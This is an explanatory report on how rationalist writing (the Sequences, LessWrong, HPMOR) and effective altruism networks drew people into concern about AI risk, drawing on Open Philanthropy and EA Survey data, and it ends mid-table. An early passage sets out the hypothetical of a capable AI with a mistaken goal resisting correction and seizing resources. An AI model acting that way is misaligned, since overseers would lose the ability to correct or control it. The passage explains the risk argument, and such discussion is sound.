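# How rationality writing and community networks bring people to concern about AI risk

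## What are the rationality community and its writings, and how did AI risk come into them?

The rationalist community is a loose network of people who want to reason better and who share an interest in probability, cognitive bias (the predictable errors of human judgement) and threats to humanity's survival. According to EA Forum's *Rationality community*, the network centres on LessWrong, a web forum that opened in 2009, and owes much to two writers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander. Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence researcher, has argued since the early 2000s that machines cleverer than people could be disastrous. Alexander, a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area, writes under a pen name. The community's rationality writing consists of essays, blogs and fiction that teach readers to notice biases and think more clearly. Its core is the two men's essays and a novel-length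 Harry Potter story by Yudkowsky. Most of this writing is not about AI, but many people who now work on the risks of advanced AI first met the subject through it.

AI-risk concern is the belief that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or permanent loss of control, and that this deserves action now. The argument for it starts from the fact that machines keep overtaking people at particular tasks, which could come to include designing AI. A system that designed AI better than its makers could improve itself repeatedly and end up far beyond human ability. The mathematician I. J. Good described this "intelligence explosion" in 1965, and Yudkowsky's institute still opened its *Strategic Plan* (2011) with it. Greater ability does not give a system good aims, because the system pursues whatever goal its makers gave it, including one they got wrong. Almost any goal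 is also easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and controls more resources, a point that *Timeline of AI safety* traces to a 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro. A very capable system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore resist correction and take what it needed. People might get no second attempt, so on this argument the safety work has to be done before such a system is built.

### An institute that set out to build AI

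The people who started the community were interested in AI before they turned to bias. In the late 1990s some of them were on the extropians mailing list, where enthusiasts discussed nanotechnology, cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and other ways to overcome human limits. *My Recollection of How This All Got Started*, a participant's memoir, describes Yudkowsky's posts about "shock levels", which argued that most people cannot think coherently about technology too many steps beyond what they already know. He set up a separate list, SL4, to discuss ideas at the fourth and most shocking level. Its members argued over whether an AI with general, human-like abilities would be safe or dangerous by default. Yudkowsky thought it would be dangerous, and the memoirist eventually agreed.

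In July 2000 Yudkowsky and two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. "Singularity" was the circle's word for the moment when machine intelligence surpasses human intelligence. The institute originally set out to build AI rather than warn against it. Until 2006 its tax forms gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", according to the timeline, and the wording changed in 2007. In a note added to *The Plan to Singularity*, his strategy document from around 2000, Yudkowsky expected a private research team to design a "seed AI", a program able to rewrite itself into something smarter. He has since disowned his writing from that period, and his website asks readers to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of "a different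 person" with the same name.

### The Sequences and LessWrong

In November 2006 Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, started Overcoming Bias, a group blog on how to hold more accurate beliefs. The Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford, sponsored it, according to Wikipedia's article *Eliezer Yudkowsky*. Yudkowsky became the other main author and posted roughly an essay a day for about two years. Readers call these essays the Sequences because he meant them to be read in order.

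MIRI published Yudkowsky's blog essays as an ebook, *Rationality: From AI to Zombies*, in 2015. Announcing the ebook, Rob Bensinger (2015) counted 333 essays in 26 sequences and put the length at about 600,000 words, roughly that of *War and Peace*. The opening sequences cover predictable errors, professed beliefs that don't affect what people expect to happen, and the habit of arguing backwards from a conclusion. Later sequences cover evolution, the use of words, reductionism and quantum physics at length, and the last part discusses ethics, Yudkowsky's own change of mind, and how groups of rationalists might organise themselves. Yudkowsky and Hanson also debated the intelligence explosion on the same blog, so a reader who came for the psychology could come across the argument about AI without looking for it.

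Little of the psychology was new. In a comment on the Slate Star Codex post *Five Years and One Week of Less Wrong* (2014), Yudkowsky guessed that 60% of the Sequences restated standard positions in some academic field, that a determined reader could find another 25% elsewhere, and that 15% was original. Alexander, who wrote the post, already had a philosophy degree when he read them and remembered "being shocked and excited by them", but five years later he and others found the same essays obvious.

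Yudkowsky moved his essays to LessWrong in early 2009 and opened the site to other writers. He also banned discussion of the singularity and artificial general intelligence there until the end of April. LessWrong's *topic that must not be named* records users' jokes about the ban, including "The Institute that Must Not be Named". LessWrong's *history of less wrong* mentions recruits from SL4, and a critical wiki article, *LessWrong*, says that most early users came from such futurist circles. Without the ban, these users might well have made the new site another list about AI, which makes the ban easier to understand. Their background also meant that some of the first readers needed no persuading on the subject.

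### Why a man worried about AI wrote about reasoning

In *Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes* (2009), posted on LessWrong, Yudkowsky described a "not-so-hidden agenda" of the site. He argued that many causes gain when rationality spreads, because it takes a little more of it than usual to see their case, even as a sympathetic bystander. His own institute was the extreme example. He wrote that "after years of bogging down I threw up my hands", and he had turned instead to "creating rationalists". He said it was fine that not all of them would be interested in his project. He wanted supporters of other causes, from atheism to marijuana legalisation, to send people to the same material, and he wanted everyone, himself included, to be able to keep quiet about their own cause while teaching. So recruitment was an aim from the start, though a loose one, since he expected to win over only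 a fraction of his readers.

His employer described the site's purpose more bluntly in its tax filing for 2009, which the critical wiki article quotes. The filing presents LessWrong as an introduction to the reasoning "relevant for careful thinking about optimal philanthropy" and about the problems to solve before anyone builds a powerful AI. Two years later, the institute's strategic plan included the tasks "Recruit supporters via LessWrong.com", keeping the forum active and making local meetups more fun. The institute called the rationality community "a critical source of funding and talent" and wanted it to grow. It claimed that the site then had over 100,000 visitors a month and that there were local groups in more than two dozen places. In MIRI's *2012 winter matching challenge* (2012), the institute described its first twelve years as largely "movement-building", through LessWrong and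 an annual conference, and announced that it now had enough supporters to turn to research. That page was a fundraising appeal, and it gives no count of the researchers the movement had produced.

People looking back have tended to give another reason. According to the forum's own history, Yudkowsky tried and failed to teach SL4 members Bayes' theorem (the rule for revising a probability when evidence comes in), then went off to do the research himself. He made less progress than he hoped and decided to teach the skills that AI safety research demands. The memoirist tells a similar story, in which Yudkowsky was so frustrated by the memoirist's own attempts at basic Bayesian reasoning that he wrote a guide to the theorem. In his preface to *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* (2015), Yudkowsky says only that he wrote to help people solve "big, difficult, important problems", and does not name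 AI as one of them.

These accounts are compatible, but the 2009 essay is about producing people who can see why a cause matters, while the recollections are about producing people who can do its technical work. By 2011 the institute wanted both. The 2009 essay is better evidence of what Yudkowsky had in mind when he began, since he wrote it before anyone could know how the experiment would turn out.

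Critics are less charitable. The wiki article describes the emphasis on rationality as a way to attract people who would otherwise be sceptical of "apocalyptic AI". The ban and the institute's plans give this view some support, but it is hard to call the aim hidden when Yudkowsky announced it to those same readers during the site's first year. A newcomer who read only a handful of essays could still have missed it.

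### A novel, a workshop company and a second blog

From 2010, many newcomers found the community through fiction. Yudkowsky began posting *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) on a fan fiction site on 28 February 2010 and finished it in 2015. His Harry has grown up with science and investigates magic by experiment, so the plot illustrates the lessons of the Sequences. By early 2017, the story had nearly 33,000 reader reviews on that site alone, according to Fanlore's page *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*.

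Accounts differ on whether Yudkowsky wrote the novel to recruit people. He has said, in a quotation in Wikipedia's article on the novel, that he had been reading a lot of fan fiction when the plot "spontaneously burped itself into existence inside my mind". A post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's present blog, instead described it as a deliberate and very successful move for AI safety, but the post was by an admirer looking back some fifteen years after the story began. Yudkowsky's use of the novel's audience is better documented. In an HPMOR author's note from the winter of 2012–13, he offered to work on the story full-time until it was done if readers gave $1 million to a new charity, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR). He added that the Singularity Institute, which paid his salary, had allowed the offer because CFAR's work was important enough.

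CFAR teaches reasoning techniques at in-person workshops. It took over this training from the institute, which had run a "minicamp" and a "boot camp" in 2011 and wanted to hand over the work so that it could concentrate on AI. In 2012, its first year, CFAR ran five workshops, including one for entrepreneurs and SPARC, a programme for mathematically gifted young people. The institute's 2011 plan had outlined something similar to SPARC, a summer course for olympiad-level students that might "discover motivated talent" for the institute's own research team.

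Alexander had been one of LessWrong's most popular authors. In February 2013 he started a blog, Slate Star Codex, which covered science, medicine, philosophy, politics and futurism, according to Wikipedia's *Slate Star Codex* article. He closed it in June 2020 and later carried on as Astral Codex Ten. AI was one subject among many, and a reader could follow him for years for his writing on psychiatry. Sam Kriss, writing in *Harper's Magazine* (2026), reported that the blog's readers also held regular meetups in about two hundred cities.

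Alexander was one of many core members who left LessWrong. The site was busiest between 2011 and 2013, and after that people moved to their own blogs, to the group houses and offices of the Bay Area, or to other projects. By 2015 some users were calling the site dead. A team led by Oliver Habryka rebuilt and relaunched it in 2017, with full-time developers for the first time. *A Brief History of LessWrong* reports that activity then recovered and held steady. So "the community" has meant different things at different times, and someone who joined in 2014 may have barely used the forum.

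### The overlap with effective altruism

Effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and argument to find how to do the most good, took shape in the same years and drew many of the same readers. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, dates from 2007. Toby Ord founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge part of their income, in 2009, and William MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded the careers adviser 80,000 Hours in 2011. Alexander wrote in 2014 that all three commented often on LessWrong or the Sequences, but that they had come to the forum from the charity movement and it was not an important influence on any of them. His statement is easier to believe because he was a leading member of the rationality community and had reason to exaggerate its influence. He did report an overlap among ordinary members. At the time, 30% of LessWrong's users considered themselves effective altruists,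 and together those users gave over $1 million a year.

Concern about AI risk spread early from the rationality community to effective altruism (EA). GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) reports that followers had asked several times whether the Singularity Institute was worth a donation. Its author knew about the issue only from LessWrong, Overcoming Bias and a conversation with the institute's president. In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder with roots in GiveWell, made AI safety one of its focus areas, and in 2017 it gave MIRI $3.75 million. The memoirist remembers this as the period when EA "started to eat AI safety". From then on, a student could hear about AI risk from a university EA group or a careers adviser without ever reading LessWrong, even if the group had originally got the argument there.

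### Hearing, believing and changing work

Saying that the community "brought someone into AI safety" can mean three things. First exposure is when a person first encounters the ideas. Watching *The Terminator* would not count, because the film does not contain the argument for concern about AI risk. Conversion is when a person becomes concerned about AI risk. Entry into the field is when a person changes their work, such as by taking a job in AI safety research or policy, or by leaving a career to train for one.

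A programmer might borrow HPMOR from a friend, move on to LessWrong, and get her first exposure there to the idea that advanced AI might escape human control. A year and a few hundred essays later, she has converted, meaning she thinks the danger is real and that people should be acting on it now. She keeps her job at a payments company, so a survey of people who work on AI risk would not include her, though a survey of LessWrong readers' opinions would count her as a convert.

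Real cases are messier, mostly because years can pass between steps, or the next step may never come. The SL4 memoirist accepted the argument in the early 2000s, worked at a startup during the following decade, and began posting ideas about AI safety in earnest only after LessWrong's relaunch. GiveWell's staff had clearly been exposed to the argument by 2010, but in 2012 GiveWell's Holden Karnofsky judged that a donation to the Singularity Institute would work against the institute's own goals, an opinion he has since walked back.

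## How many people working on AI risk came through rationality writing?

Nobody has surveyed everyone who works on AI risk about how they got there. The closest evidence comes from two surveys by the funder Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, about what brought people into the work it supports. In the second, from 2023, 11% of 329 respondents listed Yudkowsky's writing among the four biggest influences on their careers. Including LessWrong and Scott Alexander's writing could raise that to 18% at most. University groups (25%) and the careers adviser 80,000 Hours (20%) both ranked above Yudkowsky's writing.

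Those shares cover only the people whom the funder and its contacts chose to ask, and a different question would give different shares. A researcher may have first come across these ideas through a Harry Potter story and got her job through an internship ten years later. If asked what shaped her career, she is more likely to mention the internship.

### Whom the funder asked in 2020

Eli Rose and Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy ran the first survey between September and November 2020. They were looking for people who did, or might do, "longtermist priority work", meaning the work the funder's staff thought most important for humanity's long-term future. They asked well-connected advisers in fields such as AI safety, biosecurity and community-building for names. Advisers were to recommend someone only if, in a hypothetical choice, they would give up a $150,000 donation to their second-favourite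 organisation rather than see that person barred from the field. The person also had to have come to the advisers' notice, or risen in their opinion, since mid-2017, and had to know the community well enough not to find a long questionnaire about their life strange. Some of the advisers worked at organisations that the questionnaire asked about.

Rose and Zabel invited 242 people and 217 replied, a response rate of about 90%. That is remarkably high for a questionnaire that probably took three hours, even with a $200 payment, so refusals can't have distorted the results much. The choice of whom to invite matters far more, because someone who had read the Sequences and gone to work on AI safety without ever meeting the funder's contacts had little chance of being invited.

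Not all respondents worked on AI. In *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020*, Rose (2021) grouped them by the work they seemed likely to do, including technical AI work, AI policy, general government policy, global priorities research, and building the EA and rationality communities. A large group had no clear plans yet, partly because the respondents were young. Of all respondents, 61% had studied at one of the world's top 15 universities. For undergraduate degrees alone, the figure was 44%, compared with roughly 15% in a 2019 survey of the wider EA community. Respondents were also far more involved in EA than that wider community.

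Half the survey's respondents had first met the ideas by about 2015, and Rose thinks that most of the effects they reported happened between 2015 and 2018. The survey mostly leaves out people who had come through the SL4 mailing list, Overcoming Bias or the first years of LessWrong, because the advisers were looking for newer people. Rationality writing may well have mattered more for that older generation, since there was hardly an EA movement to join instead.

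### How they first met the ideas

Rose and Zabel asked how people first heard of "EA/EA-adjacent ideas", not of AI risk specifically. They defined these as a recent cluster of ideas about doing an outsized amount of good, including the parts of rationalist thought that concern improving the world. The "adjacent" ideas in people's answers were usually rationality or the work of Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) set out the dangers of machines far more intelligent than people. A respondent who read HPMOR at 15 but did not encounter the argument about AI until university would therefore count as first exposed at 15. The figures on first exposure show how people first encountered this wider set of ideas, and some of them must have encountered the AI argument later and elsewhere.

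Respondents answered in their own words. Rose then read the answers and tagged each person with up to three sources, though only about 15% needed more than one. The commonest tag, at roughly 26%, was personal contact, such as a friend, partner or relative. The other sources included:

- the 80,000 Hours website, local and university EA groups, and Giving What We Can
- the work of Peter Singer, the moral philosopher, and of William MacAskill
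- LessWrong, HPMOR and Slate Star Codex
- Bostrom's work, and Wait But Why, a popular blog with a long post on superintelligence that draws on it
- classes at school or university, nearly all of them in philosophy

Respondents were split among so many sources that each accounts for only a small share. Classes introduced only 4% of respondents, yet Rose was surprised that this was more than either Slate Star Codex or Bostrom's work. LessWrong and HPMOR had somewhat larger shares here than in the same year's EA Survey, a much larger open poll of the EA community. The rationality route may therefore have been more common among people heading for work on catastrophic risks than among effective altruists in general, but this evidence is suggestive at best because Open Philanthropy compared the two sets of results only by eye.

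Friends played a larger part than the 26% implies, because Rose used the tag only when the other person was central to the story. If a respondent read all of HPMOR after a friend suggested it in passing, then moved on to LessWrong, Rose tagged the novel but not the friend. When he counted every case in which a personal contact played any part, he got 79 of 217, or 36%. No single person had introduced more than two respondents. The other 138 found the ideas without help from a friend or relative, for instance on a website or in a lecture.

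The median age at first exposure was 20. About 27% were 18 or younger, and 9% were 16 or younger. On average, respondents thought 16 would have been the best age, and many explained that they would then have chosen a different subject at university. Open Philanthropy warns that people may remember their younger selves as readier for the ideas than they were. But if respondents are right about the age, novels and blogs have an advantage over university groups because they can reach school pupils.

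Some respondents found LessWrong and GiveWell separately and learned only afterwards that the two were connected. Rose counted 13 such cases, 6% of the total, but guessed that the real figure was much higher because nobody had asked about it. It makes little sense to ask whether these people "came through" rationality or EA.

### What they credited for their careers

After the questions about origins, Rose and Zabel asked respondents to list everything since their early teens that had raised their expected good effect on the world above that of people with similar abilities and backgrounds, and then to pick the top four. The answers came to 867 listings, including medical school, a naturally open mind and "my mom". Although respondents knew the survey was about this community, Open Philanthropy's analysis found that only 45–50% of the listings had any clear connection to EA or its neighbours.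 The rest were things like family, temperament and schooling.

A narrower set of listings, about 38% of the total, named either a specific person or one of the community's organisations, writings or meeting places. Within that set, the credit divided roughly as follows:

| Type of influence | Share of the credit |
|---|---|
| Organisations | 40% |
| Specific people, through direct contact | 30% |
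| Books, blogs and other writing | 15% |
| Groups and discussion platforms | 10% |

Respondents also rated a prepared list of 34 organisations, writings and meeting places. The list had no individual people on it, so the other shares are larger: 60–70% for organisations, 20–30% for writing and 10–20% for groups and platforms. The rationality community's influence is spread across all these categories, since Yudkowsky's essays count as writing, CFAR as an organisation and LessWrong as a discussion platform. The 15% for writing therefore leaves out some of the community's influence, and it also includes writers from outside the community, such as Singer and Bostrom.

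Rose scored the 34 items in several ways and grouped the best performers into two tiers, with no ranking inside either. The first tier did well however he counted:

- 80,000 Hours
- the Centre for Effective Altruism, mainly for the conferences it runs
- local and university EA groups
- the Future of Humanity Institute
- the writings of Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Singer

The second tier, made up of OpenAI, LessWrong and CFAR, did as well as the first or better on some measures and worse on others. OpenAI was included because it employed some of the respondents, and CFAR because of its own workshops and the programmes it ran with MIRI. Respondents were asked to count Yudkowsky's essays, the Sequences, separately from LessWrong, which hosts them. If they did, LessWrong's place in the tier doesn't depend on the essays. Three of the ten leading influences are therefore squarely in the rationality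 community, and one of them is a single author, Yudkowsky, whose writing did as well as whole organisations.

These tiers are based on small numbers. CFAR, the Centre for Effective Altruism and the Future of Humanity Institute took third to fifth place in one ranking, not necessarily in that order, and fewer than 16 people listed each. In one of the scorings, the top item scored about forty times as high as the bottom one, and no item received more than 10% of the points. Rose and Zabel had thought before the survey that a few efforts might prove more than a hundred times as influential as the rest. Their list left out no major influence. The biggest omission was Wait But Why, which only a few respondents called important. People came through many routes, and rationality writing was among the more common ones.

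### The 2023 survey

Three years later the funder repeated the exercise with people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. They included employees of AI companies, staff at technical, policy and field-building organisations, and promising people at the start of their careers. The main results came out only in March 2026, in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*, an essay by a member of the team at Coefficient Giving that makes field-building grants. One question asked respondents to name, without a list to choose from, the four most important influences on their current career path. These are the answers that at least 3% of them gave:

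| Influence | People (of 329) | Share naming it in their top four |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA Global and EAGx conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| "Broad group" (the funder's label) | 22 | 7% |
| MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong | 15 | 5% |
| LessWrong alone (part of Lightcone's figure) | 12 | 4% |
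| Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Open Philanthropy | 14 | 4% |
| Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| EA Forum | 11 | 3% |
| Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory | 9 | 3% |
| Future of Humanity Institute | 9 | 3% |
| Scott Alexander's writing | 9 | 3% |

Between 11% and 18% of respondents came through rationality writing, counting those who named Yudkowsky (11%), LessWrong (4%) or Alexander (3%). The total is uncertain because each person could name four things, so the three groups may overlap. If nobody named more than one of the three, the total is 58 people, or 18%. If everyone who named LessWrong or Alexander also named Yudkowsky, it is just his 37 people, or 11%. The true figure is probably below 18%, given how many people read all three. Including the rest of Lightcone's work and ESPR, a summer programme on rationality for teenagers that seven people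 named, would raise the upper limit to about 21%.

For the same reason, the table can't show how much of the field belongs to EA and how much to the rationality community. The 82 people who named a university group may include some of the 37 who named Yudkowsky. The funder's staff also sorted the free-text answers by hand, and the essay calls their choices somewhat subjective. An answer such as "reading the Sequences on LessWrong" could plausibly have gone into either of two rows.

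Much of what respondents wrote is not in the table. The 329 respondents could each name up to four influences, or 1,316 in total, and the published influences, including ten more at 2% each, fill only about a third of those places. The rest went to rarer influences or private ones such as "my partner", or were left empty. With answers this spread out, 37 mentions is a lot for one author. MacAskill, the next author on the list, had 17. CFAR, which was in the second tier in 2020, is not even among the influences with five mentions.

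The essay acknowledges weaknesses in these figures. The funder found respondents ad hoc, partly through field-building organisations. These organisations presumably know the people who attended their courses and conferences better than those who read on their own, so the method probably favours programmes over books. The funder's name on the survey may also have reminded respondents of its grantees, and 60% named something it was funding. The essay uses that 60% to argue that more people should take up field-building, so its author has a stake in the result. The essay also cautions that most of the effects happened between 2020 and 2022, when, in the author's view, many more people reached AI safety through effective altruism than do now.

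### Why early reading seldom makes the top four

In both surveys, rationality writing gets a modest share of the credit for careers, but it comes up repeatedly when people tell their stories from the beginning. Nonlinear, an organisation that supports AI safety work, interviewed eleven safety researchers about their paths into the field. According to Nonlinear, all eleven knew at least something about effective altruism or the rationality community, and most were active in one of them. Rationalist ideas or reading appear early in at least four of the eleven accounts. But when the researchers named the reading that had most influenced their decision to work on AI safety, *Superintelligence* and 80,000 Hours articles came up most often, with three mentions each.

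Alex Turner's account helps explain this. He read HPMOR at college in 2016. A year later, during a doctorate in artificial intelligence, he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which convinced him that AI safety was a serious problem. He then taught himself a lot of mathematics from a MIRI reading list, got to know people in the field, won an internship in 2018, and changed his research topic and supervisor. Different things introduced him to the community, convinced him of the problem and brought him into the field, over about two years. If asked for the main influences on his career, he could reasonably name *Superintelligence*, the internship or the people he met, and leave out HPMOR.

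For others the gap was longer. John Wentworth knew about rationality and AI safety at college but gave them little attention. He worked as a data scientist for five years and left his job in 2018, the year he attended a MIRI summer fellowship. William Saunders read a lot of early rationalist and EA material as a student, then took a master's degree and worked at Google for a year and a half before starting on AI safety. Justin Shovelain, by contrast, was reading Yudkowsky and others on SL4 around 2003, chose his university courses with threats to humanity's survival in mind, and later gave up a doctorate to work on them. His reading seems to have led fairly directly to his career, but he belongs to the generation that the funder surveys mostly missed.

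The wording of the survey questions also favours later events. In 2020 respondents had to say what had raised their expected impact above that of their peers, and in 2023 what mattered most to their current career path. A fellowship that led to a job is an obvious answer to either question. A blog that someone read at 16 is harder to assess, because it may have made them the sort of person who applies for the fellowship. Respondents could list only four influences, so they tend to leave out one that early in favour of a mentor or a first job. Ryan Kidd, who directs the MATS research fellowship, did include HPMOR, but he ranked it fourth, behind a university group, a book by Toby Ord and a workshop.

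None of this proves that the early reading was necessary. Of Nonlinear's other interviewees, Ondrej Bajgar began with Wait But Why, Ethan Perez with 80,000 Hours, and Vael Gates with a university laboratory that works on AI safety, and they ended up doing similar work. Eleven people are far too few for percentages, and Nonlinear says they weren't a random sample. The interviews do show the order of events, which the surveys' lists of top influences leave out.

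### The rationalist items divided opinion

The 2020 survey also asked what had put people off. For each of 34 items, respondents could say that it had hindered them as well as helped them, and separately how they felt about it. The instructions urged them to be franker than usual and to report even gut feelings. Rose classed ten of the items as rationalist or close to it, then calculated what share of the non-neutral answers for each item were positive. Many of the 34 items scored 100%. The rationalist ones scored lower on average, and more respondents reported bad feelings about them and bad effects from them.

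Respondents more often disliked an item than said it had hindered them. For all but a few items, "hindered" answers made up less than a tenth of the points, so even an unpopular item could finish with a substantial positive total. In the same survey, Yudkowsky's writing reached the first tier, and LessWrong and CFAR reached the second. Some rationalist items were very well liked, however, and one of the low scores may be a fluke, because few people had expressed any feeling about that item. The lowest score, 17% positive, went to an item Rose had not classed as rationalist.

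The rationality community's writing and institutions seem to have helped many people in this group while irritating a noticeable minority. Most respondents were deeply involved in effective altruism, so some of the irritation may be the kind that neighbouring communities often feel for each other. More importantly, Rose and Zabel surveyed people who had stayed. Someone who opened the Sequences, disliked the tone and moved on would not have been on the advisers' lists. Bad reactions are therefore probably more common among all readers than among these 217 respondents, but the survey cannot show how much more common.

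### What the surveys leave uncounted

Both funder surveys asked about careers, and one asked about first contact with a wide set of ideas, but neither measured conversion to concern about AI risk. A comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* describes a smaller survey that did ask about conversion. It collected 70 in-depth responses on attitudes to arguments about AI risk, "basically, 'what converted you'". The people who ran it offered to share the results privately and in anonymous form, so there is no public figure for what converted people.

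The respondents were also unusual. Vael Gates, one of Nonlinear's eleven, interviewed close to 100 AI researchers in the early 2020s about their views on safety. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* reports that only 39% of them had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. The 11% from the 2023 survey can't be applied to everyone in AI, or even to everyone in AI safety, because both groups include many people whom the funder's network would never have reached.

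Newer data on people entering the field mostly don't cover whether they came through rationality writing. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* used the profiles of more than 600 participants and alumni of nine fellowships to find out what they did next. More than 10% did another fellowship. MATS, which trains new researchers under established mentors, had about 2,200 applicants for roughly 120 places in its summer 2026 programme. It asked them how they had engaged with AI safety before and for how long. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* examines whether such a history helps an applicant get chosen, so it doesn't show where the interest came from.

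The two funder surveys are least informative about recent applicants to the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose about twentyfold in three years and that safety research has become a very popular subject in ordinary computer science departments. Many of the people now trying to enter the field would have been too new to appear in either survey.

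## Has this route grown or shrunk as AI became a public subject?

LessWrong now introduces a much smaller share of effective altruists to their movement than it did ten years ago. In surveys of where effective altruists first heard of EA, LessWrong's share fell from nearly a third in the first survey, in 2014, to under a tenth by 2019, and the number of people it brought in each year fell too. But rationality writing still draws people to LessWrong itself, and two of its best-known authors have since written about AI for a much wider public.

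The question, like the one in the funder's 2020 survey, is not about AI risk itself, so the trend is only a rough guide to how people hear about AI risk.

### Where the 31% for 2014 comes from

People often say that 31% of effective altruists came through LessWrong. The figure comes from *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists*, by Hurford, Reese and colleagues, which found 813 people who described themselves, however loosely, as effective altruists. Of these, 255 had first heard of EA through LessWrong, 119 through friends and 82 through Giving What We Can. Later editions of the survey put LessWrong's share for 2014 at 39.1%, apparently by counting the same 255 people but excluding the 92 respondents who answered "Other" and the 68 who left the question blank, which reduces the total from 813 to 653.

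Both figures are probably too high for the movement as a whole. The survey team posted its questionnaire on LessWrong, and it also went out through Slate Star Codex and the MIRI and CFAR mailing lists. The team could not get GiveWell or the Centre for Effective Altruism to share it. At least 288 of the 813 arrived by the LessWrong link, more than by any other. Fewer than half of those 288 said they had found the survey through LessWrong, so some may have got the link from a friend or seen it in several places. Hurford and colleagues took some reassurance from a separate survey by 80,000 Hours, in which LessWrong came second to the Centre for Effective Altruism. LessWrong was clearly one of the main ways into EA in 2014, but its exact share is unknown.

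### A smaller share and a smaller number

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, has run the more recent surveys. The table shows where respondents first heard of EA, with the 2014 figures beside those from the organisation's *EA Survey 2018*, *EA Survey 2019* and *EA Survey 2020*.

| Survey | Respondents | LessWrong | Slate Star Codex | 80,000 Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 813 | 31% | not listed | 5% |
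| 2018 | 2,593 | 12% | 5% | 8% |
| 2019 | 2,137 | 9.6% | 6.8% | 9.6% |
| 2020 | 1,912 | about 8% | about 5% | 12.8% |

The two approximate figures for 2020 are calculated from Rethink Priorities' statement that each source had lost 1.4 to 1.9 percentage points since 2019. The answer options also changed from year to year, so small differences mean little. In 2024, 7.7% of men and 3.6% of women named LessWrong.

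A source's share can fall even if it brings in as many people as before. In the 2018 survey, the number of respondents who had first heard of EA in a given year rose from a little over 200 in 2009–2012 to 700 in 2017, so a source that supplied 60 people at both times would have dropped from about 30% of the total to under 9%. But when Rethink Priorities counted recruits by the year they first heard of EA, it found that LessWrong and Giving What We Can had both brought in fewer people since 2015, while the other sources were still growing in 2017.

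The timing fits LessWrong's slump, which began after 2013 and lasted until the forum relaunched in 2017. Slate Star Codex began to bring in more people at about the time LessWrong declined, and Rethink Priorities suggested that this was partly the same community still recruiting after it had scattered to other sites. But LessWrong's share did not recover after the relaunch, even though activity on the forum did.

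One possible reason is that the survey misses many of the forum's newer readers. In LessWrong's 2023 census, 28% of the 542 people who answered the question considered themselves effective altruists, 37% did not, and the rest said "sorta". People who go straight from the forum to AI safety work without ever considering themselves effective altruists have little reason to fill in the EA Survey. A commenter on Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* also suggested that LessWrong users might dislike the EA sites and newsletters that advertise the survey.

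People who leave the movement complicate the comparison further. Rethink Priorities warned in 2020 that people who joined through one source may drop out faster than those who joined through another. If LessWrong's early recruits left in unusually large numbers, for example, later surveys understate both how many people the forum once brought in and how steep the fall was.

The share of first contacts from Alexander's blog, by contrast, rose from 4.4% in 2022 to 8.4% in 2024, but most of this apparent recovery may be due to who took the survey. The blog had advertised the 2024 survey, and about 15% of respondents arrived from it. Without them, its 2024 share was 4.6%.

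LessWrong has declined less as a later influence than as an introduction. When respondents were asked to select everything that was important in getting them involved in EA, the share choosing LessWrong fell from 44% in 2014 to around 20% in 2017, and it has stayed near that level since. So a fair number of people who first hear of EA elsewhere, such as from a podcast or a careers website, still read LessWrong afterwards and think it mattered. Rethink Priorities also found, in the 2018 data, that EA Forum members were more likely than other respondents to have come from LessWrong. These more involved members had often joined earlier, when a larger share of all newcomers came from LessWrong.

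### Coming through LessWrong did not always mean worrying about AI

In 2014, 45.5% of the 288 effective altruists who reached the survey through LessWrong's link supported work on existential risks, meaning threats to humanity's survival, while two-thirds supported work on poverty. Among people who came from the main effective altruism Facebook group, 40% supported work on existential risks. LessWrong's readers were therefore somewhat more concerned about such risks than the Facebook group, but many had taken up the movement's charitable causes without sharing the main worry of LessWrong's founder.

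The details that people gave in 2019 also suggest that rationality writing can bring people into EA without saying much about machine intelligence. Of the 35 who explained how Slate Star Codex had introduced them to EA, 17% named "Nobody is Perfect, Everything is Commensurable", an essay on giving to charity. No other post came up more than once. Of the 58 who explained how they had come through LessWrong, 24% mentioned HPMOR, a Harry Potter story, and 14% mentioned an in-person event.

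Many effective altruists took up AI risk only after joining the movement. *EA Survey 2020*, Moss and Schmiess's companion report on which problems effective altruists want to work on, found that average support for work on AI risk had risen since 2015 while support for work on global poverty had fallen. Poverty was still the top-rated cause in 2020, with AI risk roughly level with research into priorities in second place. The 2019 survey asked people whether they had changed their main cause since joining. Of those who had, 57% had moved away from global poverty, and most switches seemed to be towards the long-term future, the category that includes AI risk.

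Changes of mind explain only part of the trend. Moss and Schmiess point out that supporters of poverty work may have left, or new members may have arrived with different priorities. One reader of their report said many people he knew had lost interest because the movement had moved away from concrete, short-term good. But some people did switch, so a newcomer who first heard of EA through a charity could end up as worried about AI as someone who began with the Sequences. LessWrong's falling share of first contacts is therefore not a reliable measure of how much of the movement's concern about AI came from rationality writing.

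### Who still finds LessWrong

The forum's census has run irregularly since 2009 and includes a question about how people found the site. The answers can show whether the writing still attracts readers, whatever those readers later call themselves. *2012 Survey Results* and *2022 Survey Results* give the figures for those years, and the 2023 census repeated most of the questions.

| Census | People who took it | Mean age | Found the site through HPMOR | Worked in or studied AI |
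|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 1,195 | 27.8 | 22.1% | 3.3% |
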